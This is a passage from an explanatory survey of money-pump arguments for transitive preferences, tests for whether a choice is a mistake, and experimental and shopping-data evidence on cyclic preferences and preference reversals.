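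Gustafsson adopts a rule much like Broome's, under which two outcomes are the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between getting one for certain and getting the other for certain. The coffee drinker seems to pose a problem for this rule. Suppose the drinker now cares only about taste. If rationality requires indifference whenever two cups taste the same, one lump is the same outcome as two, and two is the same as three, so one is the same as three, even though those two cups taste different. Gustafsson answers that the drinker can tell neighbouring cups apart indirectly. One lump tastes noticeably different from three, but two lumps don't taste noticeably different from three, so one and two are different outcomes.

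Gustafsson also uses the rule against cycles that seem impossible to exploit because they involve choices nobody could offer. Suppose that Maurice prefers mountaineering even to "home when the only alternative is Rome". His preferences are cyclic again, but no exploiter can use the cycle, because offering him mountaineering would mean that Rome was no longer the only alternative. Gustafsson replies that Maurice may care about cowardice but not about what the alternative was in itself. The outcome is therefore the same as "home, without being a coward", and an exploiter can offer him a choice between that and mountaineering, perhaps after he has climbed enough mountains to prove his courage.

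### "A when I could have kept A"

The professor could try to escape the Upfront Money Pump by redescribing its outcomes. She prefers A− (contract A minus the fee) to B. But she might say that paying the fee would give her something worse, "A− when I could have kept A", and that she prefers B to that. She would then refuse the fee and, since her other preferences haven't changed, take B at the next offer. This saves her the fee but leaves her with a contract she likes less than A−.

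Under Gustafsson's rule, this redescription works only if she may rationally care whether she could have kept A. His argument about sunk costs implies that caring about this is irrational. She must then be indifferent between A− and "A− when I could have kept A", so under the rule they are the same outcome, and she can't rank one above B and the other below it.

The same reasoning counts against the choice-fitted function, which depends on her liking the history that an exploiter leads her through. Suppose the dean makes only three offers and she accepts them all. If she may not care about the swaps for their own sake, the only things left in the outcome are her contract and her money. She could have refused everything and kept A for free, so a utility function that makes her choices optimal must satisfy

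u(A, $60 poorer) ≥ u(A, no fees).

Such functions exist, but they imply that she doesn't mind losing $60. That is hard to believe of someone who prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship because it pays more.

The gambler has a stronger defence, because the excitement of watching the wheel is an experience, and nobody has to be indifferent between an exciting evening and a dull one. A professor who enjoyed haggling with the dean could make the same defence. The rule does exclude caring about the swaps for their own sake when they make no difference to anything else she values.

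The implications of Broome's limit are less clear, because they depend on whether losing the chance to keep A makes A− a worse outcome. Perhaps it does if the professor would feel foolish. Filipović raises this problem with a variation on Maurice in which he would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. To decide whether this feeling divides "home" into two outcomes, we need to know whether it changes the value of staying at home. But Filipović argues that to decide that, we already need to know whether Maurice can rationally treat the two cases as different. And if feeling silly counts, it is hard to say why Herb's hatred of buying Fiat instead of Volkswagen doesn't.

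### Whether a money pump can set the limits

Filipović argues that money pumps can't show which descriptions of outcomes are legitimate, because an exploiter trades in things like contracts and trips, however finely the victim describes them. Maurice's ranking of the four outcomes is transitive, but an exploiter can still money-pump him. Starting with a mountaineering trip, he pays to swap it for Rome and then pays again to stay at home. The exploiter then offers him mountaineering, which makes staying at home cowardly, so he pays a third time and ends up with the trip he started with.

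Broome thinks this no more shows that Maurice is irrational than buying his stolen shirt back from the thief would. By offering mountaineering, the exploiter takes away Maurice's chance to stay at home without being a coward. Filipović answers that the exploiter has no unfair advantage and knows nothing that Maurice doesn't. Filipović sees little practical reason to have transitive preferences if they don't protect people from this kind of trading.

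Foresight helps Maurice here, as it helped the professor in the standard pump. If he knows the third offer is coming, he can predict that going home would lead him back to the mountains, so he stops at Rome. The upfront version is harder to escape. Suppose he starts at home and the exploiter first asks for a fee to go away, then offers Rome, and then mountaineering. Maurice will pay the fee, assuming it isn't also cowardly to pay someone not to ask. If he instead refused all three offers, he would be at home as a coward. The fee is much like a payment to a blackmailer. It buys him something he could not have kept for free, and paying it doesn't show that his preferences are faulty.

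But the professor can use the same defence. She can say that holding A after refusing B and C is worse than holding A undisturbed, and that she paid the dean to leave her undisturbed. We can reject her excuse and accept Maurice's only if we already think that cowardice matters and that having refused two contracts does not. Filipović (2023), in *The Problem of Reindividuation and Money-Pump Arguments*, concludes that Humeans who adopt Mamou's solution must either accept Broome's conclusion after all or stop using money pumps to justify the axioms.

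### Values in the formal theory

So the limits bring in values that the formal theory was meant to leave open. Broome accepts this, since his aim was to show that the moderate Humean position is unstable. Gustafsson accepts it too, although his argument against cycles doesn't need a full account of what is good. It needs only the claim that a person must not care, for its own sake, about having followed a plan or having lost money to a pump. Most people would probably agree with him about the professor, but they might be less sure about a limit that required Maurice not to mind feeling silly.

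Filipović also objects that whether staying at home is cowardly, and how much that matters, depends partly on the culture Maurice lives in. Two people could therefore have the same preferences for the same reasons, and only one of them would be rational. The requirement also becomes less obvious, because "preferences should be transitive" no longer sounds like a rule of logic when we add "once someone has correctly described the outcomes".

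His own proposal is to stop dividing outcomes according to what the person turned down, and to accept that rationality doesn't always require transitivity. Staying home then counts as the same outcome whatever Maurice turned down, and his preferences are intransitive but reasonable. If he finds all three options acceptable, he can take the first one that comes along. The proposal also keeps the professor's loss visible, because A− is again a worse version of A. But it means that her preferences aren't irrational merely because they form a cycle, so anyone who wants to criticise them has to look at her reasons.

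Keeping transitivity as a universal requirement therefore means ruling out some tastes in advance. A Humean can still reject a utility function fitted to the professor's choices if she says she never wanted to trade in a circle. But if she sincerely says she did, the money pump gives her no reason to change her mind, because by her own account she paid for something she wanted.

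## What makes a choice a mistake

If the professor never wanted to trade in a circle, her payment looks like a mistake, meaning a choice that fails to serve the chooser's own preferences. To identify mistakes, we need evidence of those preferences besides the choice itself, since a choice always matches the preference we infer from it.

Philosophers and economists have used at least four tests for whether a choice is a mistake. A choice may be a mistake because the chooser would take it back after understanding it, because they misunderstood the options or failed to find the best one, because it depended on something that wasn't part of the decision as they saw it, or because it conflicts with their other choices. These tests often disagree, as the coffee drinker's cycle and an example from Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* show. In Schwarz's example, someone offers you £100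 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. You only have to say "181 and 457", but most people can't.

### Taking the choice back

The best-known case of someone taking back a choice involves Leonard Savage. At a conference in Paris in May 1952, he presented the axioms of his version of expected utility theory. Over lunch, the economist Maurice Allais asked him to choose between Gambles 1 and 2, and then between Gambles 3 and 4:

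| | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | – | 100% | – |
| Gamble 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Gamble 3 | – | 11% | 89% |
| Gamble 4 | 10% | – | 90% |

Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. No utility function fits both preferences. If nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires

u($500,000) > 0.1 × u($2,500,000) + 0.89 × u($500,000),

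which simplifies to 0.11 × u($500,000) > 0.1 × u($2,500,000). The second preference requires the opposite.

Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, reconstruct how he changed his mind. He pictured the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
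| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

His choice within each pair makes no difference on tickets 12 to 100, and the two pairs are identical on tickets 1 to 11. Both decisions therefore depend only on whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000. He found that he would not, so he concluded that he preferred Gamble 3 to Gamble 4 after all. In his 1954 book, he wrote that he had "corrected an error".

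Savage described a similar reaction to cycles. When he noticed that he had preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt as uncomfortable as if he had found a contradiction in his beliefs. Once he looked at the three preferences side by side, he no longer held at least one of them.

The economist Itzhak Gilboa has proposed a general test of this kind. Behaviour is rational for a person, under his test, if they wouldn't want to change it after seeing it analysed. This leaves the judgment to the chooser, so the same choice can be a mistake for one person and not for another. For example, most participants in a small 1974 experiment kept their answers to Allais's problems after reading an argument against those answers.

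Savage's error is harder to identify. Dietrich and colleagues argue that he hadn't misread the gambles or made a slip in reasoning, since he knew every prize and probability when he first answered. He even admitted that his original preferences still attracted him. He changed how he pictured the problem, and he trusted the ticket table more, perhaps because his own theory describes choices in that form.

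*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) adds that Savage settled the conflict by considering a third choice, between $500,000 for certain and a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000. He felt surest about that choice and used it to decide the other two. But someone who felt surest about Gamble 4 could use the same table to conclude they should have chosen Gamble 2 over Gamble 1.

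Savage's own example has the same gap. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because the extra cost seems small. He then reflects that he wouldn't pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car. Savage calls the temptation an error, but Dietrich and colleagues point out that he doesn't explain why. The man may care too little about $93.85 when he is spending thousands, or too much when he is spending nothing else.

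### Misunderstanding the options, or missing the best one

A second test is whether there was a fault in how the person made the decision. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) describes a person choosing an action x from a set of options X. Each action leads to a probability distribution over consequences, F(x), and a function u ranks these distributions according to what the person wants. The best choice is the x that maximises u(F(x)).

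A characterisation failure occurs if the person is wrong about which options are in X or what they lead to, as when a shopper thinks two identical painkillers contain different drugs. An optimisation failure occurs if the person fails to pick the best option according to u, as when a shopper knows the painkillers are identical but misreads which is cheaper per tablet.

The person could also be pursuing the wrong u, but Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove this. Suppose someone says people who consume a lot of sugary drinks give too little weight to their health. Evidence that the drinkers underestimate the risks would show a characterisation failure. But if the drinkers know all the consequences and still think the drinks are worth it, no further fact would show they are wrong.

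Characterisation failures are fairly easy to test for. In the main experiment by Bernheim and colleagues, people chose between options such as $14 for certain and a 50% chance of $30. Some participants had to fill in a table of each option's prizes and probabilities before choosing. They made errors in only 11% of the tables for risky choices. When one option was certain, they took it 75% of the time if their tables were correct and 67% of the time if they weren't. Someone who cared only about the average payout would have taken it about half the time. So misreading the options doesn't explain their caution.

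Other participants' errors could still have gone unnoticed, so Bernheim and colleagues also used tasks without any risk. The 50% chance of $30 became a certain payment of 0.5 × $30, which people had to work out themselves. One option was objectively better, and the tables missed a substantial share of the cases where people chose the worse one. A person can therefore pass a test of understanding and still choose badly. Such mistakes are hard to detect in ordinary decisions, where nobody else knows the right answer. Asking people how confident they are doesn't solve the problem, because they often report low confidence when they merely fear bad luck or find the options almost equally good.

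Bernheim and colleagues mostly avoid the word "mistake". They call a choice improvable if a planner with the same information, the person's own goals and a perfect ability to optimise would choose differently. Someone who takes a shortcut to save effort may choose a worse option without making a mistake, because finding the better one would have taken more effort than it was worth.

### Influences missing from the chooser's own picture

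In *Three anchorings* (2018), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong compares three reasons people might offer different prices for chocolates. In a well-known kind of experiment, people first consider whether they would pay an amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and those digits then affect the price they offer. Almost everyone calls this a bias, and nobody claims that people really value paying prices close to a number they have just heard. People would presumably also pay less if the seller were rude, and Armstrong expects disagreement about whether that is a bias. If they pay more because the chocolates taste better, almost everyone would call that a preference.

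In all three cases, one detail changes and the price changes with it. To distinguish them, Armstrong suggests looking at how people understand their own choices. In *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* (2018), he describes an agent whose valuations depend on a random number, but whose model of itself leaves the number out. He thinks we could treat the self-model as the correct account of the agent's values, and the effect of the number as a bias. The argument is stronger if the agent, whenever it knows about the effect, prevents its future self from seeing the number.

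The second condition matters because people can be unaware of things they value. A diner might think they like a restaurant for its food when they actually enjoy the quiet. If they learned this, they would probably look for other quiet restaurants, so the influence of the quiet wouldn't be a bias just because they had overlooked it. The buyer who learned about the random digits would more likely try to ignore them.

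Rude sellers remain a difficult case because one buyer might want to punish rudeness while another might be annoyed at letting it affect them. People's views of themselves can also change. A commenter on Armstrong's post imagines a philosopher who uses heroin and keeps changing their mind about whether it satisfies their real preferences, even though its effects stay the same. Armstrong accepts that there may be no fact of the matter in principle, but thinks we can often make good judgments in practice.

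### Two agents that make the same choices

Armstrong also describes two simplified agents to show why an observer can't apply this test using choices alone. Each agent watches a film and then says what it would pay for a bar of chocolate. In one film, a wheel lands on £0.01 or £100. In the other, someone eats a bar with or without nuts. Both agents offer £1 after seeing £0.01 or a bar without nuts, and £3 after seeing £100 or a bar with nuts.

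Each agent contains a modeller, which selects the details that seem relevant and sends them to an assessor, which returns a price. The assessor also receives the whole film, so a detail can affect the price even if the modeller leaves it out. The first agent's modeller sends the information about nuts but not the number on the wheel, and the second agent's modeller does the reverse.

Suppose that details the modeller leaves out are irrelevant to what the agent wants. Then the first agent has a taste for nuts and a bias towards the number, while the second has a taste for the number and a bias towards nuts. Both agents always offer the same prices, so an observer can't tell them apart from prices alone. Looking inside the agents helps only because we assume the omitted details are irrelevant, which we can't observe.

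Asking both agents whether they care about the wheel would only give us more behaviour, and we would have to assume that their answers reflected what they wanted. In economics, Grüne-Yanoff (2022) makes the related argument that treating preferences as dispositions to choose isn't enough to separate them from errors of deliberation.

### Conflict with other choices

The fourth test requires only a record of choices, and by this test every cycle contains a mistake. But we can't tell from the cycle which choice to correct, just as we couldn't tell which of the three repairs to the coffee drinker's ranking was right.

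The same problem arises with simpler inconsistencies. Infante and colleagues discuss a 1990 experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various amounts of money, while others were given the mug and asked whether they would sell it at each price. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money. The median value was $3.12 among choosers and $7.12 among sellers. Being told that you own a mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

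In another experiment, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, regardless of when the snack would arrive. Again, the inconsistency doesn't show whether an apple or a chocolate bar would have been the better choice.

Consistency also doesn't guarantee that a choice is right. A household that buys electricity from the most expensive of several suppliers every year may be consistent. But if the electricity is identical and the household only wants to pay less, each of those choices is a mistake.

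### Coffee and prime factors

The four tests give different results for the coffee drinker and for the person who can't factor 82,717:

| Is it a mistake if the chooser... | Coffee cycle | Failing to factor |
|---|---|---|
| Would take it back? | Depends on the drinker | Yes, if learning the answer counts as understanding |
| Misunderstood the options or missed the best one? | Not if the drinker knows the offers | The choice is improvable, but may not be a mistake |
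| Was influenced by something they leave out or would block? | Depends on how the drinker sees the choice | Nothing is left out, but they would remove the limitation |
| Made choices that conflict? | Yes, but the conflict doesn't show which is wrong | No |

A coffee drinker who reacted as Savage did would give up at least one of the three preferences on seeing the cycle. Another drinker might stand by all three, and would then have nothing to correct. In the factoring case, anyone who wants £100 would rather have said "181 and 457". But regretting a choice after learning more doesn't by itself make it a mistake. Someone who didn't enter a lottery may regret it on hearing the winning numbers, although staying out was reasonable. The factoring case is different because the factors follow from arithmetic the person already accepts.

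The drinker knows how much sugar is in each cup, what it tastes like, and that less sugar is healthier. From each pair, the drinker picks the cup they prefer. They can't fail to pick the best of the three cups, because there is no best cup when each is worse than another by their own ranking. A drinker who doesn't know that more offers are coming misunderstands the situation, but the Upfront Money Pump works on someone who knows the whole scheme.

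In the factoring problem, a perfect optimiser with the same information would name the factors and collect the money, so staying silent is improvable. But someone who tries the prime numbers in order has to test 42 of them to reach 181, the first that works, and would need to do more than four divisions a second to finish in time. A person who gives up may be making the best use of their abilities. Schwarz gives clearer examples of mistakes, such as going to the shop and forgetting to buy soap. The shopper could easily have bought soap and would have preferred to, but didn't think of it.

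How the drinker understands the choice matters most for the third test. Suppose one drinker follows the rule "less sugar, unless I can taste the difference". Another intends always to choose less sugar, but doesn't notice that a craving takes over when one cup is much sweeter. Both make the same three choices, but only the second makes a mistake, which is choosing three lumps over one. The person who can't factor the number knows they are slow at arithmetic, so their understanding of the choice leaves nothing out. But they would happily use a calculator, which suggests that they don't value being slow.

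Only the coffee cycle contains conflicting choices. A person who stays silent because they don't know what to say can still want the £100. They fall short of the ideal in Schwarz's textbook, under which anyone confident of the simpler facts of arithmetic is also confident of the answer. But this is a fault in their beliefs, and it wouldn't appear in a record of which outcomes they prefer.

### The inner rational agent

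Infante and colleagues object to treating inconsistent choices as errors that hide a person's true preferences. They criticise an approach in economics that tries to work out what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein used this standard in their book *Nudge* (2008) to argue for policies that steer people towards choices they would themselves judge to be better. Infante and colleagues argue that the approach treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

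They illustrate the problem with Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is displayed more prominently. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but none of his limits of attention, knowledge, reasoning or self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But these facts may not settle which is better overall. If they don't, he can, like Joe, take whichever is more prominent without an error in reasoning.

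Requiring a fully rational person to rank every pair of options wouldn't reveal what Joe had wanted all along, because SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking of cake and fruit. Money pumps can't justify the requirement either. Infante and colleagues note that someone who never exchanges anything can't be money-pumped, even though no ranking of goods explains that behaviour.

Psychologists distinguish slow, deliberate thinking from fast, automatic thinking, and defenders might identify the rational agent with the deliberate kind. But according to Infante and colleagues, deliberate thinking evolved later and mainly supports automatic thinking, so there is no reason to expect it to produce a complete and consistent ranking by itself.

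They also use Allais's problem to criticise a statistical method meant to remove errors from people's choices. Many people treat the difference between a 99% and a 100% chance as more important than the difference between 10% and 11%. Some economists propose estimating the strength of this effect from a person's answers, then removing it to find their "true" preferences. That would make sense if people were mistaken about the probabilities, but Allais's problem states them, and anyone asked to repeat them could do so correctly.

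The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can identify some mistakes without assuming an inner agent. If Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, these facts about the real Joe suggest that he would prefer fruit if he weren't making a mistake. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues responded that Joe's regrets may also depend on the situation. In front of the mirror, he regrets buying cake. But if he had brought too little money to the cafeteria to buy cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit. Asking him which situation brings out his true self doesn't help if his answer also depends on the situation.

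This is a problem for any test that relies on what a person would take back, because someone has to decide when to ask. Joe's regret would be better evidence if he regretted the cake almost everywhere except at the counter. Even then, we would need a reason to trust his judgment in most situations over his judgment with the cake in front of him.

Another reply is to define a person's corrected preferences as those of a coherent version of them who differs from them as little as possible. This avoids claims about hidden reasoning, but it doesn't give a single answer for the coffee drinker, because reversing any one of the three preferences removes the cycle. Evidence about what is good for people could break the tie, perhaps in favour of less sugar, but the correction would then depend partly on someone else's judgment about the drinker's welfare.

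The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious method that works directly with choices. It discards choices made when a person's attention or ability to process information was impaired, and ranks two options only if the remaining choices between them don't depend on irrelevant circumstances. Thoma (2021), in *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics*, argues that this method survives Sugden's criticisms if one rethinks its normative basis. Bernheim (2021), in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*, also responds directly to Sugden. But the method can't rank cake and fruit if Joe's choice depends on the display even when he is unimpaired.

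Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are mistakes. If several suppliers sell the same electricity, they think it reasonable to assume that households want to pay less, and to call it a mistake when a household buys from a more expensive supplier. Ranking the suppliers by price doesn't depend on how each household weighs its reasons. In the soap and factoring cases, nobody disputes which result the person would prefer either. No comparable ranking exists for the coffee drinker, who has to weigh health against taste.

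They also accept that people sometimes have to decide for someone else using inconsistent evidence. A doctor treating an unconscious patient may have conflicting answers the patient gave earlier to questions about treatments. The doctor can adjust those answers to fit a consistent ranking and use that ranking to choose a treatment. Infante and colleagues object only if the doctor then claims to have discovered what the patient really preferred.

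## How often people choose in cycles and whether they can be pumped

The professor, the coffee drinker and Joe are all invented. It is hard to tell whether real people choose in cycles, because they don't always answer the same question the same way. Someone who picks A over B today and B over A next week may have changed their mind, made a slip or not cared much either way. Any of these can produce choices that look circular.

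### Tversky's gambles

The best-known attempt to produce a cycle is by Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*. Several earlier experiments had looked for intransitive preferences and found no significant violation, so he designed gambles that he expected to cause one:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
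| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card showed a gamble's prize as a number, but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. The prizes of neighbouring gambles were easy to compare, while their odds looked almost the same. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small differences in odds between neighbours and choose the bigger prize, but to choose by the odds when comparing a with e.

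He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair 20 times. One participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time.

Tversky counted a person as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires preferences defined this way to be transitive. Six of the eight participants violated it, five of them significantly by his test, and every violation was in the direction he had predicted.

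One participant explained afterwards that he chose the higher prize when two gambles differed little and the better odds when they differed a lot, which is much the same rule as the coffee drinker's. When asked whether this rule could make his choices intransitive, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their own preferences were transitive.

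Tversky wanted to know whether he could produce reliable cycles, not how common they are. In a follow-up with 36 new students, 13 met his screening criterion with the original gambles. Only 6 did when he doubled the gaps between the odds, and 8 when he shrank the gaps between the prizes. So the pattern depends on the spacing of the options, and most of the students didn't show it even with gambles designed to produce it.

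### A ranking that changes with the day

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) raised the most damaging objection to these results in *Transitivity of Preferences*. They imagine a student who meets his adviser three times a week and always offers her a choice of two places. Over many meetings, she picks the alumni centre (A) over the library (B), the library over the coffee shop (C), and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. By Tversky's criterion, her preferences are cyclic.

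In fact, she always picks whichever place is closer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building each day:

| Day | Her ranking, nearest first |
|---|---|
| Monday | A, B, C |
| Wednesday | B, C, A |
| Friday | C, A, B |

Each of these rankings is transitive. But A beats B on Monday and Friday, B beats C on Monday and Wednesday, and C beats A on Wednesday and Friday. The cycle appears only when the student adds up her choices from different days, just as three voters with transitive rankings can produce a cyclic majority.

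Combining different people's choices can also produce cycles. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which each participant chose once between every pair of 17 snacks. It finds that the group's choices between Fruit Snacks, M&M's and KitKats violated weak stochastic transitivity, and that differences between people's tastes are enough to explain this. In a separate task that repeated the same questions ten times, 26 of 31 people answered consistently about Fruit Snacks and M&M's, but their answers differed from person to person.

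A different test can rule out some cycles of this kind. On any one day, a transitive ranking can satisfy at most two of the three comparisons "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". If someone has a transitive ranking on every occasion, the three shares can therefore add up to at most two:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

This is one form of the triangle inequality. The same reasoning applied to the opposite cycle shows that the sum must also be at least 1. The adviser's sum is exactly 2, while someone who always chose in a cycle would have a sum of 3.

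People can also fail the test when their choices look orderly. Suppose another adviser picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%. His majority choices form the ranking A, B, C, so he satisfies weak stochastic transitivity. But his sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, so no mixture of transitive rankings could produce his choices.

### The reanalysis and the replications

Tversky's evidence is much weaker by this test. Any ranking of the five gambles can satisfy at most four of the comparisons a over b, b over c, c over d, d over e and e over a, so the five shares should add up to at most 4. For the participant whose percentages appear above, they add up to 4.10. With only 20 choices per pair, chance could easily produce an excess that small, and the full test gives a p-value of 0.34.

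Regenwetter and colleagues found that six of the eight participants exceeded the limits, but only one by a statistically significant margin. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that Tversky had also used the wrong distribution to test his own criterion, weak stochastic transitivity, and that only one of the violations he reported was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues counted 110 later studies that still cited him as having demonstrated violations of transitivity or of rational choice.

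They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. They used Tversky's gambles with updated prizes and added two other sets, and each student again chose 20 times between every pair. Of the 54 combinations of student and gamble set, 23 fitted the transitive model perfectly and only two, both from the same student, violated it significantly.

Passing this test doesn't prove that someone's preferences are transitive. A person who has a fixed cycle but slips on one choice in three would pick A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, exactly like the adviser. Regenwetter and colleagues estimate that their test would reject about 77% of patterns drawn at random from outside the transitive limits, but a noisy cycle like this one lies within them. They acknowledge that a model with intransitive preferences might also fit their data.

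Other researchers disagree about how well the original pattern replicates. According to *Risky decision making*, recent attempts to replicate it have failed, including Birnbaum and Gutierrez's (2007) *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*. But Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications and find that many individuals violate weak stochastic transitivity in a predictable way. Ranyard and Taylor fit the choices with a model in which people compare gambles one attribute at a time.

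These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because people whose rankings change but are always transitive can also violate weak stochastic transitivity. But if their rankings varied at random, there would be no reason to expect their cycles to run in the direction Tversky predicted. To explain that direction, a defender of transitivity has to suppose that people move between particular rankings that happen to produce the same pattern as Tversky's rule.

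Response times may help separate noise from truly cyclic preferences. People tend to decide faster when they have a stronger preference, so a fast and consistent choice probably isn't noise, though a slow and inconsistent one may be. Youmbi (2024), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences*, describes a method of this kind by Carlos Alós-Ferrer and colleagues. Applying such a method to two existing data sets has revealed cycles that noise doesn't seem to explain. So some people probably have cyclic preferences over gambles, but they are a minority even when the options are designed to produce cycles.

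### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Another apparent cycle is much easier to produce. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between pairs of bets like these:

- The safe bet has a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The long shot has a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The safe bet and the long shot are each worth about $3.95 on average. People often chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot when they priced each bet separately, a pattern called preference reversal. Of 173 students, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet.

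Suppose someone prefers the safe bet but prices it at $3.80 and the long shot at $5. If they would really trade at those prices, an exploiter can sell them the long shot for $5, let them swap it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for $3.80. The person then holds neither bet, as at the start, and has lost $1.20.

Lichtenstein and Slovic later repeated the experiment with gamblers in Las Vegas, who played for real money. In an interview associated with that study, an experimenter pointed out to one subject that they had chosen one bet but put a higher price on the other. The subject saw the conflict, called it "kind of strange" and kept both answers.

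A reversal is a cycle of preferences only if naming a price of $5 means being indifferent between the bet and $5. People may instead name a price by starting from the $16 prize and adjusting too little for the odds, which would make the price a poor guide to what they want. In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They attributed only about a tenth of reversals to intransitive preferences, and most of the rest to people overpricing the long shot.

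Random error may also explain part of the gap. If it affects prices and choices differently, a group can seem to favour the safe bet more in one task than in the other without anyone's preferences changing. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) combines 323 experiments that compare choices with valuations. Once the analysis accounts for an estimate of the group's average preference, the choices look largely consistent with stable preferences. The result concerns the share of a group that favours each option, so it doesn't rule out reversals by individuals.

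### Pumping people in the laboratory

People who make reversals can lose money, whatever causes the reversals. In 1985, Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien took money from participants whose prices and choices conflicted, using the sequence of sale, swap and repurchase described above. The reversals became smaller in dollar terms but didn't go away.

Chu and Chu (1990) found a more dramatic result in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, where participants stopped reversing their preferences after about three such transactions. So a money pump can work in the laboratory, but it may not work for long.

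These participants may have discovered how much the bets were worth to them, or they may only have learned that putting a high price on the long shot would lose them money. In the second case, they would stop losing money, but we still wouldn't know which bet they prefer.

Reversals can also fade without a pump. In one experiment, people bid for bets in repeated auctions and saw the results immediately. By the fifth auction, their bids generally agreed with their choices. In another, people watched a series of lotteries played out before making any decisions, which effectively removed the reversals. Nobody had punished these people for being inconsistent, so the second result suggests that at least some reversals come from unfamiliarity with the bets.

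### The money pump index

Outside the laboratory, researchers can look for inconsistency in shopping records. The economists Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum proposed a money pump index in 2011, which measures how much an exploiter could in principle have made from a household's purchases. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, gives an example with two shopping trips. The shopper buys basket 1 on the first trip and basket 2 on the second:

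| | Cost of basket 1 | Cost of basket 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First trip's prices | 11 (bought) | 8 |
| Second trip's prices | 7 | 9 (bought) |

On the first trip, the shopper paid 11 for basket 1 when basket 2 would have cost 8, which suggests a preference for basket 1. On the second trip, the shopper paid 9 for basket 2 when basket 1 would have cost 7, which suggests a preference for basket 2.

An exploiter who could buy each basket at the prices where it was cheaper would pay 8 + 7 = 15. Selling the baskets to the shopper at the prices the shopper actually paid would bring in 11 + 9 = 20. The index is the profit as a share of the shopper's spending:

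(20 − 15) / 20 = 0.25

For a longer cycle, the index adds up the savings from replacing each basket with the next one in the cycle and again divides by total spending. A cycle counts only if every replacement was affordable and at least one would have left money over.

The 25% profit is hypothetical. Nobody traded with the shopper, and an exploiter would have had to know the prices on both trips and be able to store the goods. The shopper may also have wanted different things on the two days. Someone who buys ice cream in a heatwave and soup in a cold week can look exploitable if the index is calculated on the assumption that tastes are fixed.

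A household usually has many cycles, so Echenique and colleagues recommended taking the mean or median over all of them. But with 25 shopping trips, there are more than a trillion possible cycles of length ten alone, and computing the exact mean is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast enough for large data sets. Researchers have therefore often looked only at short cycles.

Kader replaces the full count with random samples. To draw each sample, Kader puts the shopping trips in a random order, joins each run of consecutive trips into a loop, and adds a two-trip loop for every pair that isn't adjacent in that order. With 25 trips, each order gives 576 loops. Short loops appear in more of the possible orders than long ones, so Kader gives each loop less weight the more orders it would appear in. Averaging over enough random orders then approximates the mean over all cycles.

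Kader applied this to the supermarket data that Echenique and colleagues had used, in which 396 households had at least one violation. The estimates took seconds to compute and were close to the earlier ones, which were based on cycles of up to four trips, so ignoring longer cycles had made little difference.

### How many violations come from intransitivity

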